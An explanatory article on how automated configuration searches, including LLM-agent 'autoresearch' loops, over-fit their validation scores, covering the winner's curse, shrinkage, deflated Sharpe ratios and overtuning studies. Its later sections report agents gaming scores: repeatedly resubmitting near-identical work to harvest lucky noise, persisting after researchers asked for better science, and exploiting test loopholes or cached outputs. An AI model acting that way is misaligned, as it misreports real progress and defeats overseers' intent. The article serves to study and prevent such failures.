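# Over-fitting in automated configuration search, and validation across several metrics

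## How an automated search over configurations works

Training a machine-learning model adjusts its weights, the numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the data. Before training starts, someone has to choose how many layers the model has, how far each update moves the weights (the learning rate), which data to use and, for a language model, what prompt to put before each task. The numerical choices are called hyperparameters. A configuration is one complete set of choices, including code, prompts and data handling.

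In an automated search, a program tries tens to thousands of configurations, scores each one and keeps the best. A search over numerical choices is usually called hyperparameter optimisation. AutoML is a wider term that also covers searches over model designs. Since early 2026, "autoresearch" has been a common name for a search in which an AI agent writes and runs the experiments.

All of these searches can over-fit. A model over-fits when it does well on the data it was trained on and worse on new data. A search does the same when it picks a configuration that happens to suit the particular data, random numbers or conditions behind its scores. Agents have reduced the effort of searching more than the effort of checking. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of AI research systems, finds them strong at search, drafting and coding but much weaker at validation, rejecting bad ideas and reproducibility.

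### Proposing, scoring, keeping

A search loop needs a space of permitted configurations, a way to propose one, a score, and a rule for what to keep. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026), which applies an agent built on a large language model (LLM) to aerospace control problems, sets this out formally. A person lists $d$ hyperparameters and the values each may take, so the space is the product $C_1 \times \dots \times C_d$. A proposal policy $\pi$ then maps the history of trials to the next configuration:

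$$c_{t+1} = \pi\big((c_1, s_1), \dots, (c_t, s_t)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the search score of configuration $c_i$. After $N$ trials the loop returns whichever configuration has the best $s_i$.

The incumbent is the best-scoring configuration found so far. The loop replaces it only when another configuration scores better, so its recorded score never gets worse. That score can improve even when the true quality of the configurations does not. Picking the best of $N$ configurations also does not test whether the winner's lead is larger than chance would produce. The aerospace framework leaves that test to a separate audit after the loop has stopped.

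### Where the next proposal comes from

Search methods differ mostly in $\pi$. Random search ignores the history and draws each configuration independently from the permitted ranges. AI Engineer's *Autoresearch and Automated Experimentation*, a reference guide from a conference organiser, recounts Bergstra and Bengio's 2012 argument for random search over a regular grid, which is that when only a few hyperparameters matter, a grid keeps repeating the same few values of them, while random draws try a new value every time.

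Bayesian optimisation uses some computation to choose which configuration to try next. It fits a statistical model, the surrogate, to the trials so far, and the surrogate predicts a score and an uncertainty for each untried configuration. An acquisition function combines the two into a single number. A common one is expected improvement, $\mathbb{E}[\max(0, f(c) - b)]$, where $b$ is the best score so far (higher being better) and $f(c)$ is the uncertain score of configuration $c$. AI Engineer gives a toy example in which the best observed score is 1.339. The setting with the highest expected improvement has a predicted score of only 1.149, but the prediction has a standard deviation of 0.497, so the setting has a fair chance of beating the best score.

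Evolutionary search keeps the configurations that scored well and varies them to produce new ones. One such method, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws candidates from a normal distribution over the configuration space. After each round of scoring, it updates the distribution's centre, its width and the correlations between settings to make candidates like the better ones more likely.

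An LLM agent replaces all this arithmetic with text. It reads the current best training script and a log of earlier results, then writes a new script. No one has to list the hyperparameters beforehand, so the search space is in effect every program the model can write.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

The best-known loop of this last sort is autoresearch, which Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, released in March 2026. Three files matter (Karpathy, 2026). `prepare.py` holds the data preparation and the evaluation, and nobody may change it during the search. The agent edits only `train.py`, which contains the model, the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) and the training loop. The human writes `program.md`, which gives the agent its instructions in plain language.

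Each experiment trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and then measures validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model would need to encode each byte of text it did not train on. If this number falls, the agent keeps its edit to the script; otherwise it undoes the edit and tries another. This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 in a night.

VentureBeat reported that 126 experiments in one overnight run lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. According to *‘The Karpathy Loop’* (Kahn, 2026), a two-day run of about 700 experiments found 20 useful changes, which also cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. In a smaller run that a user described for the technology publisher O'Reilly, the agent kept nine of 40 experiments and discarded 28, and the other three crashed. The pattern also works outside machine learning. According to the same article,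 Tobi Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used it on the company's templating engine and got 53% faster rendering from 93 automated changes.

Critics replied that this was AutoML under a new name. Karpathy answered, in a remark Kahn quotes, that the older methods are far weaker than "an *actual* LLM writing arbitrary code". *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026) treats the dispute as an empirical question about whether agents explore new model designs or only adjust numbers inside an old one. The answer matters less for over-fitting, because the keep-or-revert rule is the same in both cases and all 700 experiments used the same validation score.

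In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) ran the older methods on Karpathy's task. They extracted 14 hyperparameters from the training script and ran each method three times, with 24 hours of training time per run and a different seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) each time. All methods started from Karpathy's default configuration, at about 0.991. Two of them, TPE and SMAC, are Bayesian.

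| Method | How it proposes | Best validation bits per byte (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | Independent draws | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 |
| SMAC | Surrogate made of decision trees | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 |
| TPE | Estimates where good trials cluster | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 |
| CMA-ES | Evolving cloud of candidates | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 |
| Agent editing code, Qwen3.5-27B | LLM rewrites the script | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 |
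| Agent editing code, Claude Opus 4.6 | LLM rewrites the script | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 |

A hybrid in which Claude Opus 4.6 adjusted some of CMA-ES's proposals did best, at 0.9739, but the ranking near the top could easily change. CMA-ES alone ended at 0.9741 with its best seed and 0.9829 with its worst, a spread about five times the gap between its average and TPE's, and stronger language models have come out since. Every figure in the table is a validation score, the same quantity the searches were minimising.

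### Training, validation and test data

To avoid being misled by such a number, researchers usually divide the data into three sets. The training set is used to fit the weights, and the validation set is used to compare configurations during the search. The test set is kept out of the search and used only to estimate how good the selected configuration is. The validation-test gap is the difference between that configuration's performance on the validation set and on the test set.

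A test score is useful only if nothing in the search depended on it. If a researcher tests the winning configuration, dislikes the result, and sends the agent back for another round with that result in mind, the test set helps choose the next winner and becomes a second validation set. Hiding the individual examples does not prevent this because, as AI Engineer points out, a single aggregate score is enough to influence the next proposal.

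Information can leak from an evaluation set in several ways at once. *MAGNET* (2026) describes a system that builds specialised models through an autoresearch loop and uses one evaluation set to diagnose the current model's errors, choose among its successors and decide when to stop. The paper warns that the selected model may overfit to that set. It recommends reserving separate test data for the final report, or acknowledging the risk when there is too little data to split. Autoresearch has a single metric, computed on validation text, so its users must add a test score themselves.

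### Four things a gain may not survive

A real gain on the validation set can still vanish when the sample of data, the seed, the conditions or the metric changes.

A configuration that scores well on validation data can gain much less on new examples from the same source. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026), the prompt optimiser GEPA searched for better instructions on two text-classification tasks, with only 16 validation examples for each. On those examples, the winning prompts gained 25 points on both tasks, but on 600 new examples they gained only 1.6 and 4.1 points. This is the winner's curse, the tendency of the best of many noisy scores to overstate true performance. The gap is not always this large. In *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026), where a loop improved an agent that handles customer conversations, the gains from eight accepted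 updates differed by at most 2.1 points between the validation tasks and the official benchmark. Scoring the selected configuration once on untouched data from the same source can reveal an overstated gain.

Seeds matter because two training runs with identical settings can produce different results. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, describes a competition in which agents tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. To set a record, an agent needed eight training runs, on seeds it could not alter, whose average beat the target by a set margin. Results can vary even when the seed is fixed. In 42 of the agents' runs, the agent found that repeating a recipe on the same seed changed the result, because graphics processors are not fully deterministic. With the customer-service agent, the simulated customer's first message differed in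 59% of same-seed pairs.

Noise of this kind can reverse a decision to keep or revert an edit. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* reran tasks it had selected for their failures, and their success rate rose from 46.4% to 50.8% without any changes. Judging edits against the old results would have reversed 22 of 60 decisions. Rerunning both the winning configuration and the baseline on seeds not used in the search checks for this problem.

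Applying a result to new conditions, such as another model size, dataset, machine or group of users, is a larger step. Autoresearch trains for a fixed five minutes, so its score depends on the hardware. A faster processor fits more training into that time, and Karpathy says that results from different platforms are not comparable. Nanochat, the project from which autoresearch takes its training code, accepts an improvement only if it works across model depths, according to its documentation. Karpathy's 11% speed-up on a larger model is encouraging, but it comes from 20 changes measured together, so it doesn't show which of them carried over. A failure of this sort occurred when the O'Reilly user had agents rewrite the descriptions that tell a coding assistant when to use a skill. One new description was so precise that it no longer matched real users' misspelled requests. Evaluating the winner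 along a held-out axis, a dimension of variation on which the search received no feedback, can reveal such failures.

Other metrics can get worse while the search score improves, even if the data, seed and conditions stay the same. The same user's training run lowered validation loss by 5.9% and cut peak memory from 44 to 17 gigabytes. The memory reduction was luck, because the search kept changes based only on the validation score and would also have accepted a rise in memory. Guard metrics catch this kind of deterioration by setting limits on measures that the search does not optimise.

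Passing one of these checks is weak evidence of passing the others. For example, running ten new seeds on the old validation set doesn't test whether the result depends on the choice of examples, and a fresh test set from the same source can't be used to check whether the result holds at other model sizes.

### Cheating and faulty scoring

Over-fitting by selection comes from choosing among scores, and it can happen even when each score is measured correctly, the code works, and there is no misconduct. Two other things raise a search score without a matching gain in real performance, and they need different remedies.

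One is cheating, where the score comes from breaking the rules of the task. In Prime Intellect's earlier runs, agents exploited the number of samples to get past the statistical test for a record. The company responded with the fixed seeds and a checking script that the agents could not change. AI Engineer describes a 2026 report from the AI company Recursive in which candidate programs for graphics processors looked fast because they stored earlier outputs or exploited details of the timing. It is hard to say how deliberate such cases are, but intent makes no difference to the score. Even an evolutionary search, which has no intentions, will keep a program that exploits a loophole if that raises its score. Autoresearch instructs the agent not to touch the evaluation code, but AI Engineer notes that the instruction does not prove that anything enforces this rule.

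The other is a bug in the scoring code, such as an evaluator that silently skips difficult examples. Bugs elsewhere in the set-up can look similar. During the O'Reilly user's overnight run, a linter (a program that tidies source code) kept changing one learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 after the agent saved the script and before the script ran. The scorer worked correctly, but on configurations the agent had never chosen. The numbers were plausible and nothing crashed, so the user lost about four hours of computing before reading the logs.

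Retesting with new data and new seeds will usually shrink a gain that came from lucky selection, but it may not affect a gain that came from a stored answer or a miscounting evaluator, because the same faulty scorer will inflate the new result too. To find those problems, someone has to read the winning code or use a second scorer that shares no code with the first.

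## Why the best score in a search overstates the gain

The size of the winner's curse depends on how many configurations a search tries, how noisy their scores are and how much their true performance differs.

### The arithmetic of picking a winner

Suppose a search tries $k$ configurations and compares each with the same baseline. The observed gain of configuration $i$ is

$$y_i = g_i + \varepsilon_i$$

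Here $g_i$ is the true gain, the average improvement over many seeds and unlimited new data, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the noise from using one seed and a limited validation set. For a configuration that someone picked in advance, the noise averages zero and $y_i$ is a fair estimate of $g_i$. But the search picks the configuration with the largest $y_i$, which favors configurations with a large $\varepsilon_i$.

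Take the extreme case first, in which no configuration is any better or worse than the baseline. The best observed gain is then simply the largest of $k$ noise values. If these are independent and follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, the largest grows roughly like

$$s\sqrt{2\ln k}$$

The formula comes from a counting argument. The probability that a normal value lies more than $t$ standard deviations above its mean shrinks about as fast as $e^{-t^2/2}$, so about $k\,e^{-t^2/2}$ of the $k$ values should lie beyond $t$. The largest value is near the point where that count falls to one, $t = \sqrt{2\ln k}$. The argument omits a factor that makes large values rarer still, so the formula overestimates the largest value, by a good deal at the size of most searches.

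| Configurations tried ($k$) | Average of the largest noise value, in standard deviations | $\sqrt{2\ln k}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

The inflation builds up early. A search of 30 configurations already has more than half the inflation of a search of 10,000.

Now let the configurations really differ. Say a search tries 100 of them, their true gains have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3 points, and the noise has standard deviation 0.4. Variances of independent quantities add, so the observed gains have standard deviation $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.5$, and the best of them averages $2.51 \times 0.5 \approx 1.25$ points. To find how much of that is real, write $\tau$ for the standard deviation of the true gains and $\sigma$ for that of the noise. When both are normal, the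 expected true gain is a fixed fraction of the observed one:

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i \mid y_i] = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,y_i = \frac{0.09}{0.25}\,y_i = 0.36\,y_i$$

About 0.45 points of the winner's gain are therefore real, and the other 0.80 are luck. If the configurations had no true differences, the best of the 100 would still appear $2.51 \times 0.4 \approx 1$ point better than the baseline. A researcher who sees a gain of about a point can't tell from that number alone whether the configurations truly differ.

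The search is still useful. A winner with an observed gain of 1.25 points has only about a 3% chance of being no better than the baseline. Trying 1,000 configurations instead of 100 would raise the winner's average true gain from 0.45 to 0.58 points, although the observed gain would rise further, from 1.25 to 1.62. Besides inflating the reported gain, noise leads the search to pick a worse configuration. Selecting by true gain would have found a configuration with a gain of 0.75 points among the first 100.

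*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions, where a firm estimates the value of several projects and chooses the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, the chosen project's true value falls short of its estimate on average. With three projects that are all worth zero, and estimates with a standard deviation of one, the average shortfall is 0.85. It is smaller when the projects differ in value, because estimation error then changes the choice less often. Smith and Winkler's (2007) correction gives 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart and 0.21 when they are two apart. The original paper's figures, 0.22 and 0.05, were much too low because of a simulation error. Late in a configuration search, when the remaining improvements are small compared with the noise, the choice is close to the case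 where all the projects are worth the same.

### Related configurations and sequential search

The worked example assumes normal distributions, equal noise for every configuration, independent trials and a baseline whose score is known exactly. The last assumption often fails. If the baseline's score comes from one unlucky run, all 100 gains, including the reported one, are too large by the same amount. The ranking of the configurations doesn't change.

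In nearly every search, the scores are not independent, because all the configurations use the same validation examples. If those examples happen to be easy, every score rises, and this shared noise gives no configuration an advantage. When half of the noise variance is shared, the apparent gain from 100 configurations that offer no real improvement falls from 1 point to about 0.7. Similar configurations also tend to get similar scores, so 100 configurations in ten groups of near-copies, all scored on the same data and seed, behave more like ten trials than 100.

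A sequential search uses earlier scores to choose what to try next, so later configurations should be better on average, and more of the final gain may be real. But if an early configuration scored well because it suited oddities of the validation set, the search will next try similar configurations, which probably suit the same oddities. The noise in their scores will then average above zero.

The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, summarise a comparison by Schröder and colleagues of random search and Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets. Bayesian optimisation had a larger gap between validation and test performance, but also slightly better test performance. Larger validation sets reduced the part of the gap caused by selecting the final configuration, but the part caused by the optimiser adapting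 to the validation scores could persist. The gap also grew with the number of iterations, although an earlier study of 17 datasets had found no significant relation between them.

### Noise in the selection criterion

The classic treatment of this problem in machine learning is about the choice of configuration more than the inflated report. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, start from a standard decomposition. If $G(\theta)$ is the true performance of configuration $\theta$ and $\hat g(\theta)$ is its estimate from a finite sample, then

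$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g - G)^2\big] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat g] - G\big)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat g - \mathbb{E}[\hat g])^2\big]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Cawley and Talbot argued that low variance in a selection criterion is at least as important as low bias, which researchers had valued. If an estimate is two points too pessimistic for every configuration, it still ranks them correctly. But if it varies widely from sample to sample, it will often rank the wrong configuration first, even if it is right on average.

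They demonstrated this on artificial data, where they could compute the true error. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 examples each and tuned a classifier on each one by four-fold cross-validation. This method trains on three quarters of the data and scores on the remaining quarter, repeating until each quarter has been used for scoring. The cross-validation error fell throughout the tuning, but the average true error fell only for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose. The search therefore ended on a configuration worse than one it had already found, which Schneider and colleagues call overtuning.

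A second experiment kept the training data fixed and changed only the validation set. Averaged over 100 validation sets of 64 examples, the criterion tracked the true error closely, so it had little bias. But individual sets led to very different choices, from models far too simple for the data to models that badly over-fitted it. With 256 validation examples, the choices clustered much more tightly around the best one. In the worked example, using four times as many validation examples would halve the noise from sampling. If all the noise came from sampling, it would drop from 0.4 to 0.2, the winner's true gain would rise from 0.45 to 0.63 points, and the luck in its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.28.

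Tuning more settings makes the problem worse. On 13 benchmark datasets, Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier that judges new examples by their similarity to the training examples. One version used a single scale for all the input features, and the other used a separate scale for each. The two are identical when all the separate scales are equal, so the flexible version's best possible settings are at least as good as the simple version's. Yet the simple version had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets, and the flexible version was clearly better on only one. On the heart disease data, which have 13 features, the flexible version had a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a much worse test error (22.8% against 16.7%).

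The datasets were small, with 140 to 1,300 training examples, and Schneider and colleagues consider the real-world evidence limited. The evidence is still a warning for searches in which an agent may rewrite the whole training script, because such an agent has far more ways to over-fit the validation set than a classifier with 13 scales.

Cawley and Talbot also found the bias in a common research shortcut, which was to tune the hyperparameters once on all the data and then cross-validate with those settings fixed. Compared with tuning afresh inside each fold, the shortcut made the error look lower on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points, with only two hyperparameters to tune. On many datasets this was as large as the usual difference between competing algorithms. They recommend treating tuning as part of training and repeating it in every fold. This is easy for a small classifier,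 but an overnight agent search would have to be rerun in full for each fold, so most users would have to rely on a separate test set. Ways to reduce the over-fitting itself with less computation include tuning fewer hyperparameters, stopping early and averaging several good configurations instead of keeping only the top one.

### Shrinking the winner's score

The fraction 0.36 in the worked example can also serve as a correction. Multiplying the winner's observed gain of 1.25 by 0.36 gives 0.45, its expected true gain. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls each estimate towards the average of the group:

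$$\hat g_i = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_i^2}\,(y_i - \mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean true gain and $\sigma_i$ is the noise in configuration $i$'s score. Smith and Winkler proposed Bayesian adjustments like this and described them as "disciplined skepticism".

Most of the data for this calculation is in the search log. Rerunning one configuration on several seeds and rescoring it on random resamples of the validation examples gives an estimate of the noise. Subtracting the noise variance from the variance of all the observed gains then gives $\tau^2$, which in the example is $0.5^2 - 0.4^2 = 0.3^2$. This step requires the scores of the losing configurations, because the spread can't be estimated from the winner's score alone.

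When every score is equally noisy, shrinkage changes the estimates but keeps their ranking. If some scores are noisier than others, it can change which configuration ranks first. For example, an observed gain of 1.0 with noise of 0.4 shrinks to 0.36, while a gain of 0.7 with noise of 0.2 shrinks only to 0.48. Bayesian optimisation can apply the same idea by returning the configuration with the best score predicted by its surrogate model, instead of the one with the best observed score. An isolated lucky result then has less influence, because the mediocre scores of its neighbours lower its predicted score. Schneider and colleagues review an experiment by Lévesque on 118 datasets, in which choosing by predicted score could improve performance on new data.

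The weak point of Smith and Winkler's method is the assumed distribution of true gains. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), which walks through the method, explains that a wrong assumption leaves some of the bias in place. In the worked example, setting $\tau$ to 0.6 instead of 0.3 would give a corrected gain of 0.87 points, nearly double the true gain. The normal distribution may also be a poor choice. If most edits do nothing and a few help a great deal, shrinking every gain by the same fraction will understate the rare large ones. A second, independent measurement of the winner avoids these assumptions but requires more data or computing.

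### Correcting for the number of trials

Another kind of correction leaves the winner's score as it is and raises the standard that the score has to meet. Finance has developed this furthest. Investors usually test a strategy on past prices (a backtest) before trading it, and compute its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calculates the best Sharpe ratio to expect from backtesting several strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. With one year of data, the expected best annual ratio from only ten such strategies is 1.57 (the paper's approximation is meant for large numbers of strategies, and the exact figure is 1.54). With five years of data, 45 independent attempts are enough to give an expected best ratio of 1.

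Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned this into a test. It begins with the Sharpe ratio that the best of $N$ strategies without skill would reach on average:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\left[(1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{Ne}\right)\right]$$

$V$ is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials, $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. The expression in brackets approximates the expected largest value more closely than $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ does. The deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) then compares the winner's Sharpe ratio with this threshold:

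$$DSR = \Phi\!\left(\frac{(SR - SR_0)\sqrt{T-1}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma_3\,SR+\frac{\gamma_4-1}{4}SR^2}}\right)$$

$T$ is the number of returns in the backtest. The skewness $\gamma_3$ and kurtosis $\gamma_4$ account for lopsided returns and frequent extreme ones, which affect how reliable a Sharpe ratio is. The result lies between 0 and 1, and the usual pass mark is 0.95.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the test to an LLM agent's search for strategies to trade large US shares. The agent composed 100 strategies, and the log contained 102 trials. On prices from 2017 to 2021, the best strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding all the shares. This was above the threshold of 1.21 for 102 trials, but the strategy failed because its DSR of 0.86 was too low. On prices from 2022 to 2025, which the search had not used, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18, while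 holding the shares gave 0.60.

Failing the test doesn't prove that a gain is false. Gencay also ran five shorter searches of 18 trials each. All five winners made money on the later prices, with Sharpe ratios between 0.59 and 0.70, but they did little or no better than holding the shares, and all five failed the test. Passing doesn't prove that a gain is real either, because the correction allows for luck in the scores but can't detect a corrupt score. Gencay planted a strategy that could see the next day's return, and it passed with a Sharpe ratio of 34.7 and a DSR of 1.00.

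The threshold depends on the choice of $V$. Gencay uses the observed spread of the trials, which includes real differences between strategies as well as noise. In the worked example, this would set the threshold at 1.25 points, equal to the average winner's gain, even though 0.45 points of that gain are real. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026), a study of trading models, uses a formula for the noise alone, which would set the threshold in the example at 1 point.

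Any such correction depends on reporting honestly how many trials were run. In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, 545 trials and 139 days of returns gave a threshold of 0.26 for the daily Sharpe ratio, far above that of any strategy in the study. The count later reached 1,620, which would raise the threshold on the same 139 days only to about 0.29, because the threshold grows slowly with $N$. Missing a few trials therefore changes the threshold little, but reporting one trial when there were 545 removes the correction entirely, since the threshold for a single strategy is zero. Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely report how many configurations they tried, and *Machine Learning*, from the investment firm AQR, treats disclosure of the discarded results as the key to the problem.

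Gencay points out that an agent may run dozens of backtests before its operator sees any result, which makes it easier to lose track of how many were tried. But a program can also make the count easier to keep by logging every backtest, and Gencay's system does this by sending all proposals through one evaluation function. For Karpathy's two-day run, the relevant count is the roughly 700 experiments, since the 20 kept changes were selected from them.

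The formula also assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely true in a search. *VST* (2026), in which agents searched for investment portfolios, found that 47 of 852 candidates exceeded the threshold for 852 independent trials. The candidates were correlated, so the proper threshold was lower. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) grouped 2,304 similar trials into nine clusters and counted each cluster as one trial. Counting all 2,304 as independent, with the same spread between trials, would have more than doubled the threshold. Even with the lower threshold, the strategy failed, with a DSR of 0.40. A researcher who wants a strategy to pass has an incentive to find few clusters, so the grouping rule needs to be disclosed along with the count.

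Gencay expects the same approach to work for coding agents and scientific searches but tested it only in finance. In a simple, rough version, the researcher reruns the baseline to measure the noise, multiplies the noise by the expected largest value for the number of trials, and checks whether the best gain is clearly bigger than the result.

### Agents that resubmit the same work

An agent that notices noise in its scores can deliberately exploit it. In 2026 the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, described this in its own automated research runs. In each run, four to six Claude agents received a task and a description of the metric. They submitted their findings as pull requests (proposed additions to a shared code repository), each with a hypothesis and a result. The system scored every submission on a held-out metric and posted the score on a leaderboard, and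 the agents could read one another's work. A typical run lasted about 16 hours and produced a couple of hundred submissions. Because the agents saw these scores, the "held-out" metric served as a validation score.

In one task, agents had to teach a model groups of associated concepts, such as the colour red, a dog and a triangle, so that it could fill in a missing one. The score was accuracy on held-out data, as long as the model stayed coherent. It rose steadily, and the researcher in charge thought the run had gone well. A closer look showed that one agent had judged the metric "noise-dominated" and then made more than ten submissions in a row with nearly identical configurations, hoping for a lucky score. Another had dismissed the public metric as uninformative and optimised directly for the held-out one. The team thought these lapses had not spoiled the run overall.

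The other task went much worse. The agents had to gather evidence for a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions are spreading among AI safety researchers who use it, and an LLM judge scored the post. After about 150 submissions, the text had hardly changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores were noisy, and all of them kept resubmitting the same post in search of a new high score. The researchers asked for better science, but the agents kept to their original instruction to maximise the score. One agent that restarted with an empty memory went back to collecting data, but returned to chasing the score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

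When the same work is resubmitted, its scores differ only because of noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best score from ten submissions will be about 0.6 points above the work's true value. Grouping near-copies, as in the South African study, would be a mistake here because every resubmission counts as a full trial. Near-identical trading strategies get near-identical scores from the same price history, but a noisy judge gives the same post a new score each time. Averaging the scores of identical submissions would remove the reward for resubmitting.

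Telling the agent the true goal may not prevent this. Another researcher used autoresearch to have Claude write a program that redraws images as polygons. The researcher told Claude that the true goal was to do well on a hidden test set and warned it against over-fitting the validation images. Claude still used the last 13 of its 20 allowed submissions on the same algorithm with different seeds.

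The Arcadia Impact team chose its three case studies as illustrations, so they cannot show how common the behaviour is. All the runs used Claude models and the same software. The team repeated the blog-post task with another Claude model and saw much the same result, but it also changed the run length and the number of agents, and left out the interventions. That task fixed the conclusion in advance, which the team thinks may have encouraged the agents to treat misrepresentation as acceptable. Much of the evidence about the agents' aims comes from their answers to questions during the run, which could have been false, although the repeated submissions are on record. The team also gives no estimate of how much of the final scores was luck, which would have required scoring the winning submissions again.

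## How often tuning selects a worse configuration

On Cawley and Talbot's artificial data, tuning passed a good configuration and ended on a worse one. Schneider and colleagues defined this problem formally and measured how often it happens in real searches, using the published results of seven tuning studies.

### Overtuning and the validation-test gap

Take a score where lower is better, such as an error rate. Write $\lambda_s$ for the configuration tried at step $s$, $\lambda_s^*$ for the incumbent after that step, and $\text{val}$ and $\text{test}$ for a configuration's validation error and its true error on new data. After $t$ steps, the definitions are:

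$$\text{overtuning} = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_s^*)$$

$$\text{relative overtuning} = \frac{\text{overtuning}}{\text{test}(\lambda_1^*) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_s^*)}$$

$$\text{meta-overfitting} = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \text{val}(\lambda_t^*)$$

$$\text{test regret} = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{s \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_s)$$

Overtuning is the error the search would have avoided by stopping at its best incumbent. Relative overtuning divides overtuning by the largest improvement any incumbent achieved over the starting configuration. A value of 0.1 means the search lost a tenth of that improvement, and a value above 1 means it ended with a worse configuration than it started with. Meta-overfitting is another name for the validation-test gap. Test regret compares the final choice with every configuration tried, including those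 that never became the incumbent.

The invented example below shows two searches with identical validation errors.

| Step | Validation error, both searches (%) | New incumbent? | Test error, search A (%) | Test error, search B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Yes | 33 | 32 |
| 2 | 26 | Yes | 30 | 22 |
| 3 | 27 | No | 26 | 25 |
| 4 | 23 | Yes | 28 | 23 |
| 5 | 20 | Yes | 27 | 24 |

In search A, the validation-test gap grows from 3 to 7 points. But every new incumbent has a lower test error than the one before, so there is no overtuning. The test regret is 1 point, because the configuration at step 3 had a slightly lower test error than the final one but never had the lowest validation error.

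Search B ends with a smaller gap of 4 points, but it has overtuned by 2 points because its incumbent at step 2 was better than its final one. It lost 2 of a possible 10 points, a relative overtuning of 0.2. Search B still ends with a better model than search A. Overtuning measures how much performance a search lost after its best incumbent, so a researcher can't use it to choose between two search methods.

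Overtuning occurs only when the gap differs between incumbents by enough to reverse their order.

### Results from seven public studies

The seven studies mostly tuned models for tabular data. The runs that Schneider and colleagues counted used random search or a fixed grid, so earlier scores did not influence later proposals. About 60% of these runs showed no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. About 10% ended with a worse test error than their starting configuration.

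These percentages exclude about 38.5% of all runs, those in which no incumbent beat the starting configuration's test performance by at least 0.001, or a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. The analysis left them out because relative overtuning divides by the best improvement in test performance, so it is unstable when that improvement is tiny and undefined when it is zero. The 10% of included runs that ended worse than they started are only about 6% of all runs.

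But some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they started. The rule excludes any run whose starting configuration has the best test score of all its incumbents, however much worse the final one scores. The share of runs that ended worse than they started could therefore be anywhere from about 6% to 45%.

Relative overtuning can also make a negligible loss look large. If tuning could have improved accuracy by only 0.2 points and the search lost all of that gain, relative overtuning is 1. Test scores are noisy too, so using the lowest of several test errors as the reference point makes overtuning look somewhat larger than it is.

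The results differed greatly between studies. In TabRepo, a collection covering 175 datasets, and in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024), more than half of the runs overtuned and more than 15% ended worse than they started. Three collections of neural-network results showed very little overtuning, even though one of them, FCNet, had 62,208 configurations per search, but together they contributed only about 120 runs. Most of the pooled runs probably come from TabZilla, which covers 176 datasets and some 20 algorithms but has only about 29 configurations per search. The overall percentages are therefore weak evidence about searches of several hundred configurations.

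### What makes overtuning more likely

Nagler and colleagues tested every combination of four learning algorithms, ten datasets, three metrics, three dataset sizes and four validation methods, repeating each combination ten times. This made 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each.

Schneider and colleagues fitted two statistical models, one for the odds that a search had overtuned and one for the relative overtuning when it had. The table converts the models' coefficients into multipliers. For example, a multiplier of 0.53 on the odds means that they fell by 47%.

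| Change | Odds of any overtuning | Relative overtuning, when present |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.76 | × 0.88 |
| 5,000 examples instead of 500 | × 0.53 | × 0.66 |
| Five random splits instead of one | × 0.77 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation instead of one split | × 0.75 | × 0.73 |
| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | × 0.62 | × 0.61 |
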